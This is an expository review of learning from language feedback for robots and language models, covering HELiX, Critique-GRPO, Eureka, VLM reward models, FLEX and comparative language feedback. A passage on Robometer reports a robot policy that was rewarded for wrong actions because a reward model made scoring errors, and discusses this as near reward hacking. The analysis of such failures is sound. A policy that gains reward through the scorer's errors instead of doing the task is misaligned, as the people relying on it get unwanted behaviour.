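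So a correction is about 20,000 times better than a pass-or-fail score, but a demonstration is five times better than a correction, so someone who can open the lock should demonstrate how. The ranking is the same for the coffee-carrying arm, where a sentence was expected to teach more than a label but less than a guided path.

One reason to be cautious about the factor of 20,000 is that "the third digit is wrong" conveys only the number 3. Five lights on the lock, one for each digit, would work as well. The theory measures how informative feedback is, regardless of whether it comes in words. Language deserves credit only insofar as it is an easy way for people to provide that information.

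Pass or fail is also about the least informative score possible. Suppose the lock displayed how many digits were right. The learner could change one digit at a time, watch whether the count moved, and open the lock in fewer than 50 attempts. This score would help as much as being told the position of the first error. The exponential advantage of language is therefore only over sparse rewards. A reward function that gives credit for partial success can remove most of that advantage, but someone has to write the function, and language was supposed to save that work.

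### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues also built an algorithm, HELiX, that learns from such feedback. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback nearly as well as the best one. If some action is optimal under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the best action under the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward. Either the action earns that reward, or the feedback gives the agent a reason to drop the hypothesis.

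Under the three assumptions, its regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\widetilde{O}\left( T^{3/4}\, (\log N)^{1/4}\, \sqrt{\dim_{TE}} \right)$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and $\widetilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. Because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It shrinks slowly, though. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's penalty has a convenient form, such as a squared error, the bound improves to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average loss takes four times as many.

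The bound is an upper limit on regret, so a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback names the best action but gives no information about rewards, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX solves the problem in one step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap but do not resolve it.

A practical test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to approximate the parts that nobody can compute exactly. Each turn, the model proposed three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. In Battleship, it had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships, and read whether each shot had hit. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares. The test compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons to a single hypothesis and action.

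HELiX collected more of the hidden reward than the baseline in both games, with a large lead in Minesweeper. It also used 4.0 times as many tokens in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so part of the lead may come from the extra computation. Both agents read the same feedback, so the results show that agents can differ in how well they use text, but they are no evidence that text teaches more than a score.

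### When an assumption fails

Each of the three assumptions can fail in a way that is familiar from talking to people, and the lock shows what happens next.

Suppose the combination is 52841, the learner tries 52811, and the teacher counts digits from the right. The teacher says "the second digit is wrong", meaning the 1 that should be a 4. The learner counts from the left, so it rules out every combination with a 2 in second place, including the correct one. More of this biased feedback won't help, because the teacher makes the same mistake every time. Random mistakes are much less harmful because they average out.

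Xu and colleagues calculated how much bias raises the bound on regret. If the true hypothesis can fit the feedback worse than the best rival by an average penalty of up to $\Delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ in every round. With $\Delta = 0.01$, that is about 0.1 per round, up to constants, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1. Even a small bias therefore raises the bound quite a lot, and the increase per round doesn't shrink over time. Errors in working out the reward that a hypothesis implies have a milder effect, since an error of at most $\delta$ adds at most $2\delta$ per round.

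If the learner can't interpret the feedback at all, the verifier gives every hypothesis the same penalty, so the learner can't eliminate any of them. Learning is then impossible in this set-up, because the reward is hidden and the learner has no other information to use. A robot that also received a score could at least learn from that.

The worst failure occurs when feedback concerns something outside the hypothesis space. Suppose the lock also takes letters, but the learner has considered only digits, and the teacher says the third character should be K. None of the 100,000 hypotheses fits. But HELiX judges each hypothesis relative to the best-fitting one, so it can keep a set of equally bad hypotheses. If these all favor the same action, the algorithm will take it with full confidence. HELiX has no built-in check for this, unlike the cup-carrying robot that Bobu and colleagues tested.

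How often the assumptions hold depends on the task. Xu and colleagues checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found that the model's proposed hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of steps. That is a good result, but Battleship has fixed rules that the model had almost certainly read about, while no such rules describe what a person wants in their kitchen.

### Critiques and scores for language models

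Any large advantage of written feedback should show up in training language models. The feedback and the models' answers are both text, so grounding is hardly a problem. In imitation learning from language feedback, an early method, a model writes an answer, receives a critique, writes an improved answer and then trains to reproduce it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared a version of this method with training on scores and with their own method, Critique-GRPO, which uses both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 mathematics questions and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In training, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0.

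| Training method | Feedback | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.0 |
| Imitating its own correct answers | Score | 34.3 |
| Imitating its own correct rewrites | Score and critique | 35.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Score | 41.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | Score | 42.7 |
| Critique-GRPO | Score and critique | 47.1 |

How the model learned from feedback mattered more than whether the feedback was in words. Adding critiques to imitation learning improved results by less than one point, and reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong score did much better than imitation with critiques. On a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, critiques added 4.6 points, but reinforcement learning from scores was still ahead.

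Critique-GRPO combines scores with written critiques. In ordinary GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Critique-GRPO addresses this by having a second model write a critique of each failed answer. The first model then uses the critique to try again, and some of the rewrites join the training group. Training gives extra weight to correct rewrites that the model would have been unlikely to produce unaided.

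The critique helps the model produce a correct answer that it would otherwise have taken a very long time to find. The training update then uses only the score, not the critique.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well that first part works on its own. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When they told it only that its solution was incorrect, it corrected 7% of these answers. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique, it corrected 55%, even though only 60% of the critiques were valid. The lock table shows much the same pattern, where knowing where an error is helps far more than knowing that there is one.

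The benefit after training was much smaller, at 4.4 points over the better of the two score-only methods. Critique-GRPO still reached 44.6% when the critique was just the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect", which gives the same information as the score. So about two of the 4.4 points came from letting the model try again and from changes to the training rule, and about two and a half came from the information in the critique.

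A second test by Zhang and colleagues makes the critiques look even less useful. They started from GRPO and added the parts of their method one at a time. Adding critiques, with one randomly chosen rewrite per question, raised the average by 0.6 points. Choosing better rewrites added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar correct answers added 3.1. That last gain also depends on the critiques, since without them there would be no rewrites to weight. Still, adding written critiques alone to an existing training pipeline might help only a little.

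These methods had the same 4,000 questions but not necessarily the same amount of computation, because Critique-GRPO has to generate the extra answers. The critiques for Qwen2.5-7B also came from GPT-4o, a far more capable model. But when Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers, it reached 68.1%, almost the same as the 68.3% it reached in the main experiment and ahead of the 64.5% for the best score-only method. This makes it less likely that the small model was learning what GPT-4o knew.

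Two models trained from the same maths-focused Qwen model provide some evidence on whether a graded score would do as well as a critique. PRIME-Zero trained on 46,000 questions with numerical rewards for intermediate steps as well as for the final answer. Critique-GRPO trained on 4,000 questions and scored higher on all seven benchmarks for which both have results. It scored 84.2% to PRIME-Zero's 81.4% on MATH-500, and 70% to 54% on questions from a 2023 mathematics competition. The PRIME-Zero figures come from an earlier publication, so small differences may reflect how each group ran its tests. Learned rewards for intermediate steps are also a noisier guide than a lock that counts correct digits. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of critiques over scores isn't limited to badly designed scores.

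### Looking back and looking ahead

*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) studies agents with simulated bodies, which are closer to robots than language models are. It divides feedback into hindsight, which comments on what the agent just did, and foresight, which advises it what to do next. For example, "You are getting too close to the enemy" is hindsight, and "You should go left to avoid the enemy on the right" is foresight.

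The agents learned from recordings in four simulated environments: two grid worlds, a text-based household game and a robot arm that handled tools. Each recording included the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and some versions also included a line of feedback at every step. The feedback was generated without human writers, using an expert program that had full knowledge of the environment and picked the action it would have taken. Hindsight feedback compared the agent's last action with the expert's, and foresight feedback used a template to describe the expert's next action.

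Agents trained without language averaged 37.95% across the four environments. Agents trained with both kinds of feedback, phrased from fixed templates, averaged 47.81%. When Xi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the templates in many different ways, the average rose to 57.95%.

The gain of nearly ten points from feedback is respectable, since the agents without language still had the rewards. But the foresight is a demonstration given in English one step at a time, so an agent that copied the expert's actions directly would have had the same information. This feedback belongs near the bottom of the lock table, with the corrections and demonstrations. It also comes from a teacher that always knows the answer.

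The further gain from rephrasing is more surprising. In the theory, a paraphrase adds nothing because it rules out exactly the same hypotheses as the original, yet for these agents it helped as much as the feedback itself. They had to learn what the sentences meant while they learned the task, and a learner that has seen only one phrasing can easily rely on the wrong features of it. The theory assumes a working verifier from the start, but a robot usually has to acquire one, and the dimension doesn't account for the effort that takes.

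### From text to motors

These gains may not carry over to a real robot arm, partly because every experiment so far has used steps that a person can state exactly, such as a digit, a line of algebra or "turn left". Even the simulated arm chose from named commands, such as opening or raising its gripper. A real arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and people correcting it would say "lower" rather than "your elbow should have been 3.2 degrees lower".

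Telling a learner which direction to change teaches it less than an exact correction, but still much more than a pass or fail score. Suppose the hidden solution is five numbers, such as the height of a cup at five points on its path, and each can take 100 values. With only pass or fail, the learner could need ten billion attempts. With exact corrections, it needs about five. If the person points out the first wrong height and says "lower" or "higher", the learner can halve the remaining range each time, which takes about seven attempts per number, or 35 in total. This estimate holds only if the person can always see which height was wrong and can tell a cup that is slightly too high from one that is just right.

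Grounding is a much bigger obstacle for robot policies than for language models. A language model is trained on a vast number of texts in which one person points out a mistake and another fixes it, so it can act on a critique that wasn't in its training data. The demonstrations used to train a robot policy mostly show tasks going right, so its training may never connect "you tilted it too early" to a different wrist movement. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may ignore such added text altogether.

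The theory also treats each attempt as separate, with no state that carries over from one action to the next. That assumption suits a model answering maths questions, because the same question can be repeated after a wrong answer. It suits a robot less well, because an arm that has spilled the coffee faces a different problem from the one it started with, and somebody has to clean up before it can retry. But trials on a robot are also slow and expensive, so feedback that saves trials is worth more there than in a text game, provided that the robot can use it.

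The number of values to correct matters most. A path of 50 points for a seven-jointed arm has 350 numbers. At seven remarks per number, a person would need up to 2,450 remarks to correct the path. The reward function for the cup in the first section has only three weights, so 21 remarks would set them to the same precision. If the features are right, a person can teach far more with a sentence that changes the reward than with one that changes the movement directly.

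## Turning a sentence into a reward function

Before a sentence can change a reward, something has to turn its words into numbers. Take the cup of coffee again, with two routes to the person. Route A takes 5 seconds and tilts the cup 20 degrees. Route B takes 8 seconds and tilts it 5 degrees. The robot picks the route with the lower cost, where

$$\text{cost} = \text{time} + w \times \text{tilt}$$

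and the weight $w$ is the number of seconds the person would wait to avoid one degree of tilt. Route A costs $5 + 20w$ and route B costs $8 + 5w$. They tie at $w = 0.2$, and B wins only if the weight is higher.

Now suppose the person says "Be careful", and the robot correctly interprets this as a request for less tilt. That gives it the feature (tilt) and the sign (less is better), but not the weight. At $w = 0.1$, the total penalty is 7 for route A and 8.5 for route B, so the robot still takes the route with more tilt, even though its reward function now includes what the person asked for. At $w = 0.3$, the penalties are 11 and 9.5, and the robot takes route B. "Be very careful" should increase the weight, but we don't know by how many seconds per degree.

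The weight has to come from something other than the sentence, which can be a language model's guess, a search in simulation, a demonstration, or whatever a vision-language model (VLM) learned about success from its training data. Systems that turn language into rewards differ a lot in which of these sources they use, and the choice largely determines how they fail.

### Writing the reward as code

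The most direct method is to ask a language model for the reward function. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), a person types an instruction and a language model fills in the parameters and weights of a reward function whose general form engineers have already fixed. A motion controller, rather than the language model, then chooses the motor commands by searching for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward.

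For the cup, the language model would have to choose a value for $w$ using only its general knowledge of people and coffee. It might guess well, since most people feel much the same about spills. But it can only adjust terms that the engineers included. If they left out tilt, the model has to translate "be careful" into a change to some other term, such as speed.

*Eureka* (2023) removed that restriction by having the language model write the whole reward function, and then improved the result by trial and error:

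1. GPT-4 reads the task and the simulator's code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation on each candidate.
3. A separate measure of success picks out the best candidate, and GPT-4 receives a written summary of how training went.
4. GPT-4 edits the best candidate, and the cycle repeats.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in the Isaac benchmark and on 15 of 20 tasks in the Dexterity benchmark. Its first batch of candidates, before any editing, also did better than the method from *Language to Rewards*, which had the same number of attempts and could draw on some components of the expert rewards. Eureka did worse with the older GPT-3.5, but still matched or beat the experts on most Isaac tasks.

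Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones, and many of these trained better policies than the expert rewards did. Two reward functions can therefore score most behaviour differently and still both train a competent policy, so you can't judge a generated reward by how closely it resembles an expert's.

Eureka can beat experts at reward design, but it doesn't get the weight from the sentence either. It finds a weight that leads to success, as measured in step 3. If that measure only checks whether the cup arrives, routes A and B both pass, and the search does not favor $w = 0.3$ over $w = 0.1$. Someone has to write a measure that counts spills, which is easier than writing a full reward function but is the same kind of work.

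The search also needs a simulator. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods like Eureka depend on ground truth from the simulation. Code can refer to the cup's tilt because the simulator stores it as a variable, whereas a camera in a kitchen provides only pixels.

Research on generated reward code has continued, for example in *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025). For real robots, though, much recent work has dropped the code and uses a vision-language model to compute rewards from video, as in *Large Reward Models* (2026). This makes the reward harder to inspect and adjust, because a person can read a line of code that multiplies tilt by 0.1 and change the number to 0.3, but a vision-language model has no such line to edit.

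### Scoring the video

A vision-language model (VLM) used as a reward model takes an instruction and a video of a rollout, and outputs a score for how well they match, so nobody has to define features or weights. But robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure and is bad at recognising it.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made examples of failure from videos of successful rollouts by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a complete failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short so that the robot appeared to stop before finishing. Other models generated and checked these labels. Lee and colleagues then trained two VLMs on about 45,000 examples to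 score each rollout from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

On 2,831 test rollouts with scores checked by people, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. Without the invented failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Errors also varied widely between robots. The larger model had the lowest error overall but was off by 1.39 points on one two-armed robot. The general-purpose models in this comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

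Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning, and compared them with a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
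| Person | 75% | 90% |

This is a strong result for a reward that needs only a typed sentence. RoboReward and the person differ by two trials out of 20 on the drawer task, which could easily be chance, and by five on the monkey task. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

The mistakes behind the weaker results would be obvious to a person. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored a rollout 5 out of 5 when the gripper had slipped past the handle and the drawer was still shut. It scored another 2 out of 5 when the drawer had opened. It also gave full marks to a rollout in which a monkey was still hovering above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the failed drawer attempt, it described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling. They suspect that the model assumes the usual sequence of events from partial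 evidence.

Even a low rate of false positives can hurt training when the robot is still bad at the task. Suppose a reward model assigns the top score to every success and to one failure in ten. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces 5 successes and 95 failures in 100 attempts, so about two thirds of the top scores go to failures. Training can still work if those failures have nothing in common, because successful behaviour scores better on average. But if they are all the same behaviour, that behaviour scores as well as success, and the policy can learn it instead.

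Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, report something close to reward hacking. They used the smaller RoboReward model both to score a robot's attempts and to decide when one had succeeded. The model often gave the maximum score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, so attempts ended early and training reinforced the wrong behaviour. This is the clearest evidence in these studies of a policy learning from a reward model's errors, but it comes from a rival group that used RoboReward differently from its designers. It also doesn't show that the policy moved towards the errors over time, as it would in full reward hacking. Testing for that would require tracking the scores and the true success rate during training to see whether they diverge.

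Robometer scores every frame instead of only the whole attempt. Liang and colleagues trained it on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, using two signals. The first is a progress label for each frame of a successful demonstration, based on the frame's position in the video, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. Failed attempts have no such labels because nobody knows how much progress a failure represents, so for those the model learns to predict which of two videos better fits the instruction. The pairs compare a success with a failure, the right task with a different one, or a video with a version that partly runs backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

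The comparisons helped substantially. Liang and colleagues tested how well each model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from -1 to 1. Training on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64, which means the model ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47, but they use a five-point scale, which produces more ties, and ties lower the score.

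As a reward for reinforcement learning, Robometer raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task, where RoboReward reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward produced no improvement.

Chen and colleagues skipped the training altogether. Their method, TOPReward, shows an ordinary VLM the video so far, states that the robot has completed the instruction, and asks whether that is true. The reward is

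$$r_t = \log P(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to time } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

They use this probability because open models are poor at stating a sensible percentage, even when they can follow the video. For successful videos with the correct instruction, the average reward was -1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%. With an instruction from another task, it fell to -5.04, or about 0.6%. The score therefore depends on the instruction, but 19% is low for a task the robot has completed, so the scores are useful for comparing rollouts but shouldn't be read as the chance of success.

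Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a robot policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps that raised the reward. Over ten trials per task, with credit for partial success, the total score rose from 28.7 out of 60 with ordinary imitation to 40.7, and all six tasks improved. This is a fairly safe way to use an unreliable reward, because the policy only copies what a person did and every step keeps a positive weight of at most 2. A false score can make the policy copy a bad step more closely but can't lead it to find a new way to exploit the reward.

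These reward models are hard to rank by accuracy because each group's method wins on its own tests. A common test measures how steadily the reward rises over a video of a successful attempt, with 1 as a perfect score. Chen and colleagues report 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer, while Liang and colleagues, using other videos and a slightly different formula, report 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer. TOPReward is sensitive to how the prompt is formatted, which might explain some of the gap. The test is also weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a reward that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. In the Robometer experiments, the version trained on progress alone scored 0.93 but was still poor at telling success from failure.

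None of this sets the weight on tilt. The RoboReward rubric grades the final state of the scene, so if nothing spills, routes A and B both deserve a 5 because each ends with the cup in the person's hand. Robometer's progress labels run from 0 to 1 in any successful demonstration, whether or not the cup stays level. In effect, the weight on tilt is close to zero until coffee spills. A person could add "without tilting it" to the instruction, but these models were trained or tested on instructions about what to do rather than how to do it. Liang and colleagues add that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect. A request to hold the cup gently may have the same problem.

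### Choosing the features

Language can also play a smaller role, choosing which features the reward contains while the weights come from another source. FLEX, the system that widened "laptop" to "electronics", works this way. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* breaks each correction into three operations, always in the same order.

The "add" operation prompts a language model to check whether the current features already cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. "Generalise" prompts the model for the intention behind the correction and rewrites any feature that is too narrow for it. "Mask" then goes through the features one at a time and removes those no longer relevant. The operations run in this order so that new features can also be widened and masking applies to the finished list.

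The table gives the reward each method achieved in a simulated grid world, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

| Edit needed | Only add | Only remove | One open-ended prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

FLEX was expected to win on scenarios built around its own three operations. The column for the open-ended prompt is more informative, because that method used the same language model, GPT-4o, and could make any edit. It did badly even when it only had to add one feature. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might need less guidance.

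Once the features are right, FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations. The cup example shows why the features come first. FLEX assumes that people choose a route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. Suppose the person demonstrates route B. If the reward contains only time, the model gives that choice a probability of just 5%, so the demonstration looks like a mistake. After "be careful" has added tilt, the same demonstration helps the robot estimate $w$, the weight on tilt. A person with $w = 0.3$ would choose B about 82% of the time, and a person with $w = 0.1$ about 18% of the time. If the robot initially considered those two weights equally likely, it should now be 82% sure of the higher one, and two more demonstrations of B would make it 99% sure.

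The sentence and the demonstration complement each other, but somebody still has to provide demonstrations, which language was supposed to make unnecessary. FLEX also needs a way to measure each feature. Its generalised features rely on every object having a text description of its properties, so that the code can look up whether a phone, for example, counts as electronic.

Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, divides the work similarly but keeps all the features. A language model reads an instruction alongside a demonstration and marks which parts of the robot's state are irrelevant to the instruction. Training then penalises the reward function for changing its output when only those parts change. With "stay away from the laptop", for example, moving the person's chair shouldn't change the reward. When the instruction is vague, the language model first uses the demonstration to work out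 what the instruction refers to. If it marks the wrong part, the reward function learns to ignore something the person cares about, and even a demonstration that shows this clearly may not be enough to correct the mistake.

QuickLAP goes further than either by taking a weight from the person's words as well as from their nudge. If the language model proposed 0.1 for tilt, the nudge implied 0.3 and the system counted both equally, the result would be 0.2, where the two routes tie. In four simulated driving scenarios, Abi Nader and colleagues found that a version using only language came close to the full system. Adding nudges mainly made the results more stable across scenarios and prevented changes to the weights of the wrong features.

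This suggests that a language model can guess the weight quite well when the features are few and the preferences ordinary, but it may not do so in general. Kwon and colleagues had GPT-5 mini watch failed rollouts and write corrections that included how far to move, and none of its corrections rescued a rollout. Choosing a distance is different from choosing a reward weight, but in both cases the model has to supply a number that the words don't specify.

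### Formulas and sentences compared

A handwritten reward function contains decisions that a sentence leaves open, such as how many seconds a degree of tilt is worth and what shape each penalty takes. In the cost above, a tilt of 20 degrees is four times as bad as one of 5 degrees, but real coffee doesn't spill at either angle unless it reaches the rim. An engineer has to choose between a linear penalty and one that starts at the rim, while a person who says "be careful" hasn't chosen and may never have thought about it. The formula also ranks every possible rollout, including ones nobody imagined, and the ranking may be absurd in places.

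Sentences are most useful for supplying what the formula left out. The formula for the cup in the first section had no term for tilt. An engineer would have to think of tilt in advance to include it, while the person drinking the coffee can notice the problem when the coffee sloshes. They can also give the reason, as in "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", which allows a system like FLEX to protect the phone as well. The fact that Eureka's rewards outperformed the experts' is not evidence that sentences can fill such gaps, because Eureka searches for rewards that score higher on a measure of success somebody has already defined.

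A preference label can help the robot estimate the weight. If a person prefers B to A and isn't making a mistake, $w$ must be above 0.2. A correction can provide the same information if the robot treats it as a comparison. Suppose the robot has just taken route A, with B as a known alternative, and the person says "be careful". The robot can infer that the person would have accepted three more seconds to save 15 degrees. This inference fails if the person didn't know that the careful route was slower.

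When a learned reward converts a sentence into scores, the policy trains only on those scores. A mistaken high score reinforces a bad rollout just as a correct one reinforces a good rollout, so the policy learns any scoring error that occurs often enough in training. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which fits rewards to preference labels on criteria that people name, also warns that optimising a detailed but inaccurate reward can produce unwanted behaviour. When RoboReward gave top marks for the wrong object, the error was in the scoring, so repeating the instruction would not have fixed it.

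People can catch some of these errors before training by using the reward model to score a few rollouts they have already judged, including failures that look like successes. The correlation Lee and colleagues found in simulation suggests that this check is worth the effort. But people also need to keep checking the robot's behavior during training, because that behavior changes, and a reward model that was accurate on the old policy's failures may assign the maximum reward to a new kind of failure.

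## Adding words to preference labels

In the earlier coffee cup example, route A is faster and route B tilts the cup less. Ten people watch both routes and click on the one they prefer. Five choose A because they put speed first, and the other five choose B because they put care first.

When ten people split 5 to 5 between routes A and B, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of zero, just as it would if the routes were identical and everyone had guessed. But when asked which route was faster and which was more careful, all ten pick A for speed and B for care. They disagree only about whether speed or care matters more, and a single overall label mixes that disagreement with their agreement about what happened.

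With separate labels, the robot can look for a route that is both fast and level, which all ten people would presumably prefer to A or B. The overall labels on this pair don't show that such a route would be better, but labels on other pairs would, since everyone would choose a fast, level route over B. So an overall label loses the most information when each rollout is better on a different criterion, which is probably common early in training, when most rollouts have some flaw.

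Separate labels also remove the 5 to 5 split, which was the only evidence of how these people trade seconds against degrees. If no route is both fast and level, someone still has to choose between speed and levelness.

### Remarks as directions

One way to add words is to drop the second rollout and have the person say how the first one should change. This is comparative language feedback, and *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* describes how a robot can learn a reward from it:

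1. Researchers collect pairs of rollouts, each with a sentence about how the second differs from the first. The sentence expresses no preference. "Move faster" fits any pair in which the second rollout is faster, even if nobody wants a faster robot.
2. One network turns each rollout into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a language model turns each sentence into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Training lowers the loss
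$$-\log \sigma\left(\psi^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\right)$$
where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the sentence points in the direction that leads from the first rollout to the second.
3. A person watches one rollout and says, for example, "move slower". The sum $\phi + \psi$ then stands for an imaginary rollout, changed in the way the person asked. The reward function trains on a preference label in which the imaginary rollout beats the real one.

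The method gets a second kind of label from the same remark. The person could have said "move farther from the pan" but didn't, so a pragmatic listener would infer that the imaginary slower rollout should also rank above the imaginary rollout that keeps farther from the pan. If the reward is a weighted sum of speed and distance, the first label shows that slower is better, and the second shows that one step slower is worth more than one step farther away, a comparison that "be careful" did not provide.

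That second inference can be wrong. A person who cares most about distance from the pan might still say "slower" if the arm was already far enough away. The method also captures amounts poorly. Training pulls every sentence's vector towards length 1, so "slightly slower" and "much slower" probably move the imaginary rollout about equally far.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on ten people who taught a real arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks and 20 comparisons, and after every five they rated the rollout that the robot currently ranked highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were higher with language, and the difference was statistically significant. The 23.9% improvement in subjective scores comes from a survey afterwards, which asked about factors such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it.

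The 11.3% time saving is per query. It is small given that people giving remarks watched half as many rollouts, so thinking and typing must have taken up much of the time they saved. Nine of the ten people found language time-efficient, and only one found comparisons so. But eight found comparisons convenient, against six for language.

Erdem Bıyık, who helped to lead this work, makes a much bigger claim in a later overview, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, which describes learning from language as "almost 2× faster in wall-clock time" than learning from comparisons. Taking 11.3% less time per query allows about 13% more queries in the same time. For learning to be twice as fast overall, each remark would also have to teach nearly 1.8 times as much as a comparison. That isn't implausible, but the user study doesn't report such a ratio.

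The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), added a rule for choosing which rollout to show next. The rule picks the rollout on which the person's remark should reveal the most about the reward. Ten people gave this version survey scores 8.31% higher than the version that picked at random, but the difference in their ratings of the learned behaviour could have been due to chance. The robot had only 32 rollouts to choose from and showed 20 of them, so the two versions must have shown many of the same ones.

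In their simulations, as the number of comparisons grew, the learned reward got better at predicting the simulated person's choices, but the rollout it ranked highest got worse. A reward function can therefore do well on held-out preference labels and still pick a bad rollout, which matters because the robot would use the top-ranked one.

The sentences for the real arm, about 500 in all, described only three features: speed, distance from the pan, and success at picking up the spoon. The method is therefore much better at recognising paraphrases than a robot with a few buttons, but it can't respond to many more kinds of request. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that people will say vaguer things, such as "Be careful around that stove", and will mention several features at once. Their method doesn't yet handle either.

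### Naming the criterion

Freeform Preference Learning, the method from Torne and colleagues, keeps both rollouts and adds names for the criteria. An annotator watches two videos side by side and picks the better one on each of several criteria, such as speed or hygiene. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the name of the criterion $c$ as an extra input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_{\text{win}},\, c) \,-\, r(\tau_{\text{lose}},\, c))}}$$

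Here $\tau_{\text{win}}$ is the rollout the annotator preferred on that criterion and $\tau_{\text{lose}}$ is the other one. If the annotator marks the two as equal, the method drops the label. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the video and a question about the score on $c$, and outputs a score for every moment. The reward $r(\tau, c)$ is the sum of those scores. Because the reward depends on the criterion, Route A can have a high reward for speed and a low one for care.

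To turn several rewards into one policy, Torne and colleagues then score every recorded rollout on every criterion and rescale the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They add these numbers to the instruction and train a vision-language-action model to reproduce the recorded actions from the images and this longer instruction. A clumsy rollout stays in the training data as an example of a low smoothness score. When the robot is in use, the operator types in the scores they want.

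For the ten people with the coffee, one policy could serve both groups. Five would ask for a high score on speed and five for a high score on care. Whoever enters the scores has to decide how much speed is worth relative to care. Torne and colleagues list choosing good values for these scores as an open problem.

### Where the 38 points come from

Torne and colleagues report a gain of 38 percentage points. In the abstract, this figure appears to cover four real-world tasks and two simulated ones. In the body of the paper, it covers only the real-world tasks, and the detailed results support the body. These are the success rates on the real robot, with about 20 rollouts for each method on each task:

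| Task | Imitation, with successful rollouts added | Overall labels on extra pairs | Labels on named criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate a slice of toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The 38 points are the gap between 75% and the 37% average of the runner-up, an imitation method that uses no preference labels. The average gap to the best other method on each task is 30 points.

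The middle column is the fairest comparison for judging what the words add. An annotator who judges five criteria gives five labels per pair, so Torne and colleagues collected overall labels on several times as many pairs to get a similar number of labels. Matching the number exactly was too expensive on the shorts task, but they still spent more time collecting overall labels than labels for named criteria. The extra pairs barely raised the average, which was 33% with overall labels on the original pairs alone.

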